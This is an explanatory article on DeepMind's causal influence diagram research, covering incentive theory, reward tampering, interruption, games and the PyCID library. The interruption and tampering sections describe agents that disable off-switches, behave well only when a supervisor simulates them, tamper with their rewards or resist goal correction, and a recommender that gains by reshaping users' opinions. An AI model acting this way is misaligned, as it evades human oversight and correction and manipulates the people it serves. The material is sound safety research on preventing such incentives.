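# "Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams" (2021) and DeepMind's causal incentives research

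## What is a causal influence diagram, and which incentives can it reveal?

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's decisions, what it is trying to maximise, and other relevant variables. Its arrows represent causal effects or the information the agent has when it decides. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out what an agent would benefit from learning, changing or reacting to, before anyone builds it or observes its behaviour. They worry that training can give an AI system unintended incentives, such as to avoid correction or manipulate its users.

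*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, published on 30 June 2021, reviews about two years of work on this theory. Its authors were Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey, Lewis Hammond, James Fox, Eric Langlois and Shane Legg, researchers at the AI company DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Toronto. They posted it on the blog of DeepMind's safety researchers and crossposted it to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, credited the working group behind the post with four papers in major conferences and journals. One sets out the general theory, and the other three deal with interruption, reward tampering and games.

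The general theory developed over three papers. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, defined two incentives, one to observe a variable and one to intervene on it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, pointed out that these definitions covered things an agent could never bring about. A chess program would always have an "intervention incentive" on its opponent's immediate resignation. The paper added two narrower concepts, the response incentive and the control incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, then merged the two preprints into a paper for AAAI, a large annual AI conference, and changed three of the four names. The observation and intervention incentives went back to their older names in decision analysis, value of information and value of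 control. The control incentive became the instrumental control incentive, to distinguish control as a means to an end from influence that is only a side effect.

### Nodes, arrows and policies

The post's example is a one-step Markov decision process, the smallest case of the model that underlies reinforcement learning. The agent sees a state S1 and takes an action A1. The world then moves to a new state S2, which determines a reward R2. In the diagram, A1 is a decision node (a square), R2 is a utility node (a diamond), and the two states are chance nodes (with rounded edges). Causal arrows run from S1 and A1 to S2, and from S2 to R2. The arrow from S1 to A1 is an information link, which means that the agent knows S1 when it acts.

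Missing arrows matter too. No path leads from A1 to S1, so the agent cannot change its starting state.

The graph alone shows that S2 depends on S1 and A1, but not how. A structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), specifies how. It gives every node except the decision a function that determines the node's value from its parents and its own random term. It also gives the probabilities of the random terms, which are independent of one another. The agent chooses the decision's function, called the policy, which is a rule for acting on what the agent observes. Adding a policy turns the SCIM into an ordinary structural causal model of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. A policy is optimal if no other policy yields a higher expected total of the utility nodes.

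Pearl's models define interventions exactly. The intervention do(X = x) sets a variable X to the value x by replacing X's function with the constant x and leaving all other functions alone, so the change spreads only to variables downstream of X. A soft intervention replaces X's function with a new function of the same parents instead. Interventions can also be nested. For example, $U_{X_d}$ is the value the utility U would have if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. This quantity is central to the definition of an instrumental control incentive.

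Influence diagrams are decades older than this research. Decision analysts drew them to help people make better decisions, and did not require every arrow to be causal. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a system trained on an objective will do, which does require every arrow to be causal. In an appendix to the AAAI paper, they compare pairs of diagrams that agree on the probability of every outcome under every policy. In one pair, one of the diagrams lacks a real causal arrow from X to the utility. It fits the same data as the other, but leads to the wrong conclusion about whether the agent would gain from controlling X.

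### Four incentives and their tests

A variable has **value of information** if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. One checks this in a given SCIM by comparing the highest expected utility the agent can achieve with and without an information link from the variable to the decision. The variable must not be downstream of the decision, because the link would then create a cycle.

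The graphical test for value of information uses d-separation, a standard rule for telling whether one variable can carry information about another once certain others are known. Information can travel along a path whichever way the arrows point. Knowing W blocks the path if W is in the middle of a chain (X → W → Y) or is a common cause (X ← W → Y). If two arrows meet at W (X → W ← Y), the path is blocked unless W, or something W causes, is known. The graph allows X to have value of information exactly when an unblocked path connects X to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes.

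The 2019 preprint by Everitt and colleagues gives the example of a system that recommends calorie intake to maximise a user's fitness. The system observes a tracker's step count and an estimate of walking distance based only on that count. Physical activity, which the system cannot observe, has value of information, but the distance estimate has none because it adds no information about fitness once the step count is known. The tracker's firmware illustrates the head-to-head rule. Firmware and activity both affect the step count, so a system that knows the count would still benefit from learning that the firmware counts too many steps.

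A variable has a **response incentive** if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention on the variable would change the decision in some circumstances. The agent need not observe the variable directly, as long as it observes something the variable affects. To check for a response incentive, one first deletes every information link whose observation fails the d-separation test, because an optimal agent can ignore that observation. The resulting diagram is called the *minimal reduction*. A response incentive on X is possible exactly when the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision.

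A variable can have value of information without a response incentive, or the reverse, as the AAAI paper shows with a university that predicts applicants' grades. The predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school. By assumption, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the grade, and gender affects neither. Gender therefore doesn't help predict the grade, so its link to the decision is removed. The school's link remains, which makes a response incentive possible on race but not on gender. Race has no value of information, because the school already provides all the information about the grade that race could add. If the university hides the school from the predictor, race no longer affects the decision and the response incentive disappears, but race gains value of information, because knowing it would now improve the predictions. For fairness, the relevant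 incentive is the response incentive, because Everitt and colleagues prove that it exists on a sensitive attribute if and only if all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair, in the sense that a change in the attribute would change the decision.

A variable has **value of control** if the agent would gain from being able to choose how it behaves, by replacing the variable's function with one of its own. The graph permits this when a directed path, which may run through the decision, leads from the variable to a utility node in the minimal reduction. In the fitness example, the agent would gain from better firmware because the recommendation relies on the step count, whether or not the agent has any means of improving the firmware.

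An **instrumental control incentive** adds the means. It exists on X if, for every optimal policy, there is a situation the agent can face and an alternative decision d for which

$$E[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq E[U \mid \text{observations}].$$

The test for this incentive is whether expected utility changes when the decision's effect on X changes and its other effects stay fixed. The graphical criterion is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. The path is necessary because X is the same under every decision if the decision has no path to X, and changing X doesn't affect utility if X has no path to a utility node. To show that any graph with such a path can have the incentive, Carey and colleagues build a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and all other variables are 0. The agent gets a utility of 1 by choosing 1. If X instead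 took the value it would have had under the choice of 0, utility would fall to 0.

Designers can remove an instrumental control incentive by separating the value of controlling something from the ability to control it. The 2019 preprint considers a question-answering system whose reward depends on whether its answer turns out correct. People read the answer and act on it, so the diagram has a path from answer to world to reward, and the system may gain reward by making a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a respected system that forecasts a company's bankruptcy could bring it about. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had proposed tossing a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer but the reward is always zero, so the diagram has no arrows into the reward and controlling the world has no value for the system. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine scores it once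 the truth is known. Controlling the world would still have value, but there is no arrow from answer to world, so the system has no instrumental control incentive.

For the one-step decision process, the four tests give these results.

| Concept | Name in the preprints | S1 | S2 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Observation incentive | possible | no | no |
| Response incentive | Response incentive | possible | no | no |
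| Value of control | Intervention incentive | possible | possible | possible |
| Instrumental control incentive | Control incentive | no | possible | possible |

In the post, Everitt and colleagues write as though S1 has the first three incentives, but the theorems show only that its graph allows them. Each criterion is sound, meaning that if it rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has it. Each is also complete, meaning that if it doesn't rule out an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it, so no test using the graph alone could rule out more. "Possible" in the table therefore means that some model with the graph has the incentive, though the particular model being studied may not.

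Two models with the same graph can have different incentives. Let S1 be a fair coin that lands 0 or 1, and let the agent see it and then choose 0 or 1. If the reward is 1 when the action matches the coin and 0 otherwise, seeing S1 raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1, and every optimal policy responds to S1. Controlling S1 would not increase the reward, because the agent already gets the maximum. Now suppose the reward is the sum of the coin and the action. Choosing 1 is best however the coin lands, so S1 has neither value of information nor a response incentive, but controlling the coin would raise the expected reward from 1.5 to 2.

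A graph can permit an incentive that the actual model lacks, but the 2019 preprint predicts that this is rare. It cites a theorem by the statistician Christopher Meek, which shows that almost all probability distributions have the dependences their graph allows, and expects a similar result for incentives. The model with the sum is evidence against this prediction for value of information. If its rewards or probabilities shift a little, choosing 1 remains best in both states, so a whole range of neighbouring models also lacks the incentive. The two cases differ because small changes in the numbers easily create dependence but don't easily change the best decision.

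The same distinction explains why completeness took work to prove. Howard defined value of information in 1966, and others had shown by around 2000 that the d-separation test was sound. An open path allows X and the utility to depend on each other, but seeing X may still not raise the best attainable utility. Everitt and colleagues say that an earlier proof by Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen missed the step from dependence to higher utility, which they supplied by constructing a model in which observing X does raise it. Two other groups independently reached the same completeness result after the 2019 preprint was online. For value of control, earlier work had established only that a variable must lie upstream of a utility node, a condition the AAAI paper sharpened. The paper also introduced the response incentive and the instrumental control incentive, with criteria and proofs for both.

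### A recommender that gains by changing opinions

This research most often uses the example of a system that picks posts for a user to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect clicks. A path therefore runs from the decision through the influenced opinions to the utility, so the graph permits an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest that this incentive could arise in practice, for example, because a more emotional user may be easier to predict, and so easier to supply with posts that get clicks.

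"Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams" also proposes a remedy, which is to reward the system for the clicks predicted from a model of the user's *original* opinions instead of for actual clicks. The posts still influence the user's opinions, but the influenced opinions no longer lead to the utility node, so the system has no incentive to control them.

For example, suppose the system chooses a whole sequence of five posts in a single decision, then shows them in turn until the user doesn't click one and leaves. The user clicks each cat post with probability 0.5. They click the first panda post with probability only 0.4, but a user who clicks it comes to like pandas and clicks every panda post after it.

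Five cat posts yield 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125, or about 0.97 expected clicks. Five panda posts yield 0.4 × 5 = 2.0, because a user who clicks the first clicks all five. No mixed sequence does better. A system that maximises clicks therefore shows only pandas, and by changing what the user likes it gets more than twice the expected clicks it would get from cats.

The redesigned objective treats the user's opinions as fixed, so each panda post counts at 0.4. The panda sequence scores 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.0256 + 0.01024, about 0.66, against 0.97 for cats, so the system shows cats. The 0.66 is also the nested counterfactual in the definition above, which is the expected number of clicks if the user sees pandas while holding the opinions they would have had after seeing cats. It differs from 2.0, so in this model the original system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's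 opinions.

Changing one probability can remove the incentive without changing the graph. If a user who has clicked a panda post clicks later ones with probability 0.5 instead of 1, the panda sequence yields about 0.78 clicks, and even the original system shows only cats. The user's liking for pandas doesn't affect clicks on cat posts, so the system gains nothing by controlling it.

The redesign requires a prediction about the user as they were before the recommender influenced them. Carey and colleagues suggest a predictor that treats posts as independent of one another, or one trained on data in which each user saw a single post. The panda example violates the independence assumption by construction, and one post per user leaves far less data to train on. They also warn that if another variable is a proxy for opinion, an incentive to control that variable may produce the same choice of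 posts. The redesign also keeps the arrow from posts to opinions, so the system can still change opinions as a side effect, as critics pointed out.

### What the theory assumes

All four criteria apply to diagrams with one decision. That decision can be the choice of a complete policy, just as the recommender's was the choice of a complete sequence. Single-decision diagrams also cover supervised learning and contextual bandits, in which a system makes one choice in each situation. Later work extended the criteria to diagrams with several separate decisions.

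The analysis assumes that the agent is optimal. In their 2019 preprint, Everitt and colleagues say that perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but they defend the assumption because increasingly intelligent systems approach that limit. A recommender that never discovers the value of the first panda post will go on showing cats, even though the incentive exists. The theory predicts what capable optimisation would favour, so a weak system's good behaviour is poor evidence that the incentive is absent.

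The analyst must also know the causal graph. Everitt and colleagues reply in the AAAI paper that many of the arrows follow from the designers' choices about what the system observes and is rewarded for. This is a fair answer for the arrows around the objective, but it does not help with the arrow from posts to opinions, which is a claim about people. The whole recommender example depends on that arrow. The causal structure must also stay fixed, because these diagrams are awkward to use when one event determines which causal links exist later.

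A causal influence diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is. The recommender's graph would look the same even if changing the user's opinions produced only a thousandth of an extra click. Designers choosing between two imperfect objectives would often want to know how strong an incentive each one creates.

The diagram describes the world, but an agent acts on its beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. The 2019 preprint lists this as an open problem, along with the assumption that the agent reasons causally about its own choices. A recommender that wrongly modelled its users' tastes as fixed would expect 0.66 clicks from the panda sequence and not choose it, even though an accurate diagram of its situation permits an incentive to influence those tastes.

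## What did the theory explain about interruption, reward tampering and games?

When a learning algorithm rests on false assumptions about its environment, the agent it produces behaves as if they were true. Langlois and Everitt (2021) used this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* to explain how reinforcement learning agents respond to interruption. For each algorithm, they drew a diagram of the environment it assumes and looked for incentives in that diagram instead of in one of the real environment.

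### Interruption

An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the action the agent chooses is the one that happens. Langlois and Everitt drop this assumption by adding a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action a happens in state s if the agent's policy is π. If nothing overrides the agent, this equals π(a | s). A supervisor who forbids an action sets its probability to 0. Because the function may depend on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who first tests the policy in a simulation, or who inspects a neural network's activations before letting it act.

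Three of the algorithms they study learn a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward that follows when action a takes place in state s. The policy normally picks the action with the highest value. After each step, the algorithm adjusts the value of the action that took place:

$$Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \alpha\,[R_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - Q(S_t, A_t)]$$

Here α is the step size, γ discounts later rewards, and $V_{t+1}$ is an estimate of what the next state is worth. The algorithms differ only in that estimate:

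- Q-learning uses $\max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a)$, the value of the best next action.
- Virtual Sarsa uses $Q(S_{t+1}, A')$, where A' is an action drawn from the agent's own policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses $Q(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1})$, where $A_{t+1}$ is the action that really takes place, after any override.

Suppose a robot's shortest route crosses a square where a supervisor stops it half the time. In this invented example, with no discounting, the robot's reward is 10 if it gets through and 0 if it is stopped. It can also take a detour to press a button that disables the off-switch, but this lowers the reward to 8. Q-learning values the square at 10, because the best next action is to move on, so the robot takes the short route. Virtual Sarsa gives the same result once the robot stops exploring, because its own policy would move on. Empirical Sarsa averages over what actually happens and values the square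 at 5, so the robot takes the detour.

Black-box methods, such as evolution strategies, try out whole policies and keep those that collect the most reward, without using a table of values. Any effect that overriding the agent has on reward therefore influences which policies they keep.

In the diagram, the decision node is the policy, because the agent no longer fully controls its individual actions. Arrows run from the policy and $P_A$ to each action. An information link runs from $P_A$ to the policy, since training can reveal how the supervisor behaves. The agent can gain by adapting to $P_A$ only if a route from $P_A$ to a reward through the policy meets another that bypasses the policy. If they meet before the route through the policy reaches any state, the agent may gain by changing the policy itself, for example to look harmless to an overseer. If they meet later, it may gain by steering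 towards states with less supervision, for example by disabling an off-switch.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignore the arrows from $P_A$ to the actions, so neither incentive can arise. Empirical Sarsa ignores only the arrow to the current action, so the agent has a reason to steer but no reason to disguise its policy.

| Method | Effects of overriding it ignores | Disables off-switch | Hides its policy |
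|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | All | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | All | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Those on the current action | Yes | No |
| Black-box optimisation | None | Yes | Yes |

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had already shown in 2016 that interruptions affect what ordinary Sarsa learns but not what Q-learning learns. Jan Leike and colleagues found the same difference in small grid environments in 2017. They suspected that it arose because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about a policy other than the one in use, while Sarsa is on-policy and learns about the one in use. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy but converges to the same values as Q-learning.

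Langlois and Everitt also extended the earlier results from interruption to any kind of override, but this did not require a diagram. Their one-sentence central proof is that $P_A$ does not appear in the equations that Q-learning solves, so the solution is the best policy for a world without overriding. The diagram's contribution was to separate steering from disguise, the distinction on which empirical Sarsa and black-box optimisation differ.

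### The gridworld experiments

Langlois and Everitt designed one environment to test whether an agent would disguise its policy. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the other one. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, completing the task earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which gives it a reward of −3.

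They trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and each reached the same policy in all 100 runs. The expected rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, must abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, must abort | 0.6 |
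| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and always completed the task would earn an average reward of 1.8. The three table-based algorithms began with this honest policy because of how they broke ties, then learned policies that earned less. The evolution strategy needed far more training data, but it learned a policy of behaving well only when simulated. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when an AI system cooperates until it can safely stop. They say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor catches them and discovers that the reward is flawed.

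The other two environments came from Leike and colleagues. In the off-switch grid, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the button alone, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy pressed it. In the whisky grid, the agent can earn a small reward by drinking, after which random moves replace 90% of its actions. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank, and the other two did not. An agent that ignores overrides of its actions leaves its off-switch alone, but it also fails to avoid damaging itself. Designers can treat the two cases differently by recording the action the agent intended, so that drunkenness counts as a feature of the environment. This works only when the override depends only on the policy's behaviour in the current state.

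The paper gives the number of runs on these two grids as 10 in one place and 15 in another, and their length as 10 million or 100 million steps. The final policies agreed across runs, but virtual Sarsa's tendency to press the button rose again late in training, probably because of a fixed learning rate.

The experiments check the mathematics, but they are weak evidence about large systems. Every environment was small enough for a table of all states and actions, and none of the agents used a neural network. Langlois and Everitt also shrank the whisky grid to make learning easier. The convergence theorems require that every action keeps being carried out in every state, which a strict supervisor would prevent.

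The theory did not explain one result. In a task with three possible actions, where the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely, REINFORCE behaved differently from all the other algorithms. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work. This is a serious gap because REINFORCE is a simple policy-gradient method, and developers commonly use methods of that family to train language models.

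### Reward tampering

A capable agent might also interfere with the process that computes its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this problem in a paper that the philosophy journal Synthese published in 2021. Reward tampering can take three forms:

- **Wireheading:** The agent changes the program that computes its reward. For example, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code through certain sequences of moves, which a capable agent could use to set its own score.
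- **Feedback tampering:** The agent influences the people or data that train its reward function.
- **Input tampering:** The agent leaves the reward function alone but feeds it false information. A self-driving car might exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

Wireheading and feedback tampering both alter the reward function, so the paper treats them as one problem. In the diagram, this problem appears as a path from the agent's action through the later reward function to the reward. For input tampering, the path runs through the observations that the reward function receives.

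The paper's running example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks. The agent can correct this by visiting the user, but it can also change the reward function itself by stepping on special tiles. An optimal standard agent changes the reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

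**Current-reward-function optimisation**, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, has the agent evaluate all future states with its current reward function. This removes the arrow from later reward functions to the reward the agent is maximising. The drawback is that the agent's goal changes whenever its reward function does, so it may undo its own earlier work.

If the agent plans for such changes, a new path appears from its action through the next reward function to its next action. It then has a reason to keep its present goal, so in the example it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Designers can remove this path too, by making the agent plan as though it would keep its present goal. Such an agent doesn't resist correction and ends up gathering diamonds. Everitt and colleagues connect this with the work on interruption, saying that Q-learning may naturally produce agents that ignore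 changes to their goals, and some versions of Sarsa may produce agents that plan for them. However, an agent that ignores such changes has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents or to find out what the user will want next.

**Uninfluenceable reward learning** makes the reward depend on something the agent cannot change. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, the reward depends on the user's true preferences, and the user's behaviour is evidence of them. No arrow in the diagram leads from the agent's actions to those preferences, so the agent in the grid visits the user at once to learn more, provided it knows the user is trustworthy.

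The drawback is that designers must specify how the evidence relates to the true preferences, which nobody can observe directly. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. The agent's incentive to learn these preferences can also be dangerous, for example if it forcefully interrogates the user. Another version uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Designers then don't have to specify how evidence relates to preferences, but the agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

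**Model-based utility functions**, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, address input tampering. They calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world rather than directly from its observations, which cuts the arrow from observations to reward. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera gains nothing if it still believes there is no diamond. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, even though further training may change how the agent encodes them. The agent could also gain by tampering with its own model of the world, unless it plans as though that model will stay the same.

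The paper acknowledges that all of these solutions are older than the causal analysis. The analysis contributed a common explanation for them. Each solution either evaluates the future with the current version of something the agent could change, or relies on a hidden quantity the agent can't influence. The first kind must deal with goals that change over time. Hidden quantities are harder to specify and take more computation.

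The diagrams also make assumptions explicit, because each missing arrow is a claim about the world. The strongest results for current-reward-function optimisation assume that the reward function has no direct effect on the world. That assumption fails if other agents can read the reward function, since the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. A 2016 paper by Everitt and others had already made the required assumptions under a single name, but the diagrams show which assumptions each agent needs. For example, an agent that ignores future changes to its goals doesn't need the assumption that the reward function carries no information about how the world works.

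Everitt and colleagues work out how optimal agents would behave, but their paper contains no training experiments. They describe practical algorithms and empirical tests as an important next step. Even with a perfect defence against tampering, designers would still have to specify a good reward.

### Games

To draw an agent that protects its present goal from its future self, Everitt and colleagues had to treat its present and future selves as different players. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch had introduced diagrams with several players in the early 2000s. They showed that such diagrams can be much smaller than game trees, which draw every possible sequence of moves, and that splitting a diagram into parts can make a game exponentially faster to solve. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) defined which parts of a diagram count as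 subgames and used them to rule out threats that would be irrational to carry out.

The 2021 post illustrates this with a store and a customer. The store knows whether it is overstocked and charges either full or half price, without knowing how much the customer wants the product. The customer knows how much they want it, sees the price, and decides whether to buy without knowing the stock level.

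The following figures are invented for illustration. The full price is 10 and the half price is 5. With probability 0.55 the customer is keen and values the product at 12, and otherwise they value it at 7. An overstocked store loses 3 if nothing sells.

The customer's decision can come first, because the stock level doesn't affect the customer's payoff. A keen customer gains 2 by buying at full price and 7 at half price, so they buy either way. Other customers would lose 3 at full price and gain 2 at half price, so they buy only at half price. The store can now compare its options:

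| Stock | Expected payoff at full price | Payoff at half price | Best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not overstocked | 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 | 5 | Full |
| Overstocked | 5.5 − 0.45 × 3 = 4.15 | 5 | Half |

This works because the customer's decision and payoff form a subgame, a part of the game that one can solve for each price without knowing the store's policy. Hammond and colleagues find subgames by using the d-separation test to check which other decisions and probabilities could affect a player's best choice. The diagram shows that the store's policy is irrelevant to the customer's choice once the price is known, because no arrow runs from stock to the customer's payoff.

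A game tree does not show this subgame. With two stock levels, two kinds of customer, two prices and two replies, the tree has 16 endings. The customer cannot tell apart positions that differ only in the stock level, so the tree must group them, and a subgame cannot contain only part of a group. The tree therefore has no subgame smaller than the whole game.

This matters if a keen customer threatens to buy only at half price. If the store believes the threat, it always charges 5, and the customer never has to carry out the threat. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is not credible, because a keen customer who faced the full price would gain 2 by buying and nothing by refusing.

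A subgame perfect equilibrium requires the players' policies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. This rules out the threat in the diagram, where the customer's decision is a subgame, but not in the tree, where the only subgame is the whole game. Hammond and colleagues prove that every subgame perfect equilibrium of the diagram is also a subgame perfect equilibrium of the corresponding tree. The converse is not always true, and it is false in this example.

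Everitt and colleagues present this in the post as an advantage of the diagrams, and for subgame perfection it is. But game theorists could already reject the threat in a tree with a stricter test, trembling hand perfection, which requires a policy to still be best if other players occasionally make mistakes. If the store sometimes charged full price by accident, a keen customer would lose by refusing to buy. Hammond and colleagues prove that this test gives the same answers for diagrams and trees. Diagrams still have an advantage because they need only a simpler test, and they also show how to solve the game in smaller pieces.

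Some games do not divide this way. In another example, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a hiring algorithm that doesn't know whether the worker is hard-working or lazy decides whether to offer them a job. Each side's best policy depends on the other's, so one has to solve for both together.

The paper did not yet analyse incentives in games. Incentive analysis requires arrows that represent causal influence, and the paper's arrows represent only probabilistic dependence. The authors named a causal interpretation as future work.

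### Software

The group also released PyCID, a Python library that performs these calculations. Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021) explain in *PyCID* that existing Python libraries for influence diagrams were hard to install and did not support causal diagrams or diagrams with several agents. They built PyCID on pgmpy, a library for probabilistic graphical models, and NetworkX, a graph library.

A user defines a diagram by listing its arrows and naming the decision and utility nodes. PyCID can then report which variables could have each of the four incentives. If the user also supplies probabilities and payoff functions, PyCID can find optimal policies, simulate interventions and calculate how much an observation is worth to the agent. For games, it finds Nash and subgame perfect equilibria. Fox and colleagues demonstrate this with two taxis that take turns choosing whether to wait at an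 expensive hotel or a cheap one. The game has three Nash equilibria in which neither taxi randomises. In the only one that is subgame perfect, the first taxi takes the expensive hotel and the second always goes to the hotel the first did not choose. The library can also generate random diagrams, which helps researchers look for counterexamples to a conjecture.

The group released a package for drawing diagrams in papers written with the typesetting system LaTeX. Causal Incentives' *Causal Influence Diagram Latex Tutorial* explains how to draw nodes and arrows, label incentives and colour each player's nodes, but advises users to sketch the diagram elsewhere first.

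PyCID is still available but no longer appears to be in active development. According to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, the last release and the last code change both date from 19 September 2023. In August 2025, it listed 14 open issues and no activity in the preceding 90 days. The 2023 release, version 0.8.2, was still the newest on 1 December 2026. Fox and colleagues had planned to add incentives for several decisions and several agents, but the package page, Causal Incentives' *PyCID*, still describes incentive analysis only for diagrams with one decision.

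## What did the post count as progress, and how did other researchers judge it?

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues cited the software as a sign of progress, along with sound and complete criteria for four incentives, two new concepts, a common explanation for several older remedies for reward tampering, and peer-reviewed papers. They ultimately wanted a precise language for incentives, which would help researchers reason more clearly and build on each other's work.

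### The evidence in the post

The proofs are the most reliable part of this record because anyone can check them. Later researchers can rely on them even if they do not share the authors' hopes for the theory. But the proofs do not show that the incentives in the diagrams are the ones that matter in real AI systems, and conference peer reviewers do not test that either.

The shared explanation for the reward tampering remedies is harder to count as progress. The diagrams explained why known ideas should work, so there was little risk of a wrong prediction. The interruption experiments were a stronger test because the agents could have behaved differently from what the diagrams implied, but the agents were tested in tiny grids.

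For a proposed language, the best evidence is that other people choose to use it. Everitt and colleagues found it encouraging that "several other research groups" had adopted causal influence diagrams, and gave three examples. The AAAI paper by Everitt and colleagues cites six works for the same purpose, but three of those come from the group itself. The other three match the examples in the post:

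- Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter (2020) analysed whether an "unambitious" agent, one with no incentive to seek power in the outside world, would try to break out of its box. Hutter was also a co-author of the group's reward tampering paper.
- Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg (2020) studied how an agent can learn a reward function without being able to influence it. Legg is an author of the 2021 post.
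- Koen Holtman (2020) designed agents that are indifferent to human intervention. He had not written with the group.

Only Holtman's work is clearly independent. The other two also use the language, but they are weak evidence that outside researchers found it worth learning. All three come from the small field of AI safety theory, and none concerns a deployed system.

The post has no such case either. It offers no comparison with what a careful researcher would have found without a diagram, and the authors do not say what result would count against their approach. They are open about unfinished work, though. They planned to extend the incentive concepts to several decisions and several agents, apply them to fairness and more safety problems, and clarify what decision and utility nodes mean. They also listed two limitations to study: a critique by Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, and influence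 that arises as a side effect.

### Reactions to the post

The comments under the post were friendly and mostly technical. Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, pointed the authors to two papers on policies that act along only some causal paths. The topic was close to their interruption work, which asked whether an agent adapts to its supervisor along particular paths. He warned that, except in very simple models, anyone using the methods in one paper would also face the problems treated in the other. One of the authors replied that a paper looked relevant to another of their projects, and called this "the benefit of speaking the same language".

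Shpitser also mentioned new work that puts a separate causal model inside each state of a Markov decision process. This could help when events change the causal structure, which causal influence diagrams are known to handle poorly.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical learning theory for AI alignment, had not found in the paper whether every game in the group's framework has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium, so she asked. The authors replied that it depends on how players can randomise. An equilibrium exists if players can use one random draw to coordinate all their decisions (a mixed policy), but may not exist if they have to randomise separately at each decision (a behavioural policy).

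An invented game illustrates the difference. A player chooses heads or tails twice but forgets the first choice before making the second. An opponent who sees neither choice guesses heads or tails. The player wins if the two choices match and differ from the guess. Otherwise the opponent wins.

With a mixed policy, the player tosses one coin and chooses either two heads or two tails. The opponent can do no better than guess at random, so each wins half the time and neither can improve. With a behavioural policy, the player randomises each choice separately, so the two choices sometimes differ, which always loses. The player's best reply to any way of guessing is therefore to always choose two heads or always choose two tails. But the opponent would then guess that choice and the player would want to switch, so no pair of policies is stable.

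The authors added that an equilibrium in behavioural policies does exist if every player remembers their earlier decisions and what they knew at the time. Koller and Milch had shown that a weaker condition, sufficient recall, is enough. The question matters for these diagrams because it is easy to draw a forgetful player by leaving out an information link.

Rohin Shah, who also worked at DeepMind, posted the summary he planned to run in his alignment research newsletter. He introduced the diagrams by saying that worries about wireheading and manipulation are fundamentally worries about wrong incentives, then described the results on interruption, reward tampering and games. He gave no opinion of the work in the summary.

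He had given one in an earlier issue, about a blog post on reward tampering. The post used a grid inspired by *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. The authors counted it as tampering when the agent moved the word "Reward" so that rocks became rewarding. Shah would have called that a legitimate way to play. He thought the example showed how fuzzy the idea of "what affects the reward" is, and he agreed with another contributor that current-reward-function optimisation seemed to need a very sharp boundary. Whoever draws a diagram has to set that boundary first, by deciding what belongs to the reward function and what belongs to the rest of the world.

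On 16 July 2021, about two weeks after the post appeared, Shah raised a broader doubt in the Alignment Newsletter. He was discussing the scaling hypothesis, the idea that sophisticated behaviour emerges when developers train ever larger networks on enough varied data. If the hypothesis is right, he wrote, the data matter much more than the training objective, and analyses based on the reward function will probably not predict much about the systems people build.

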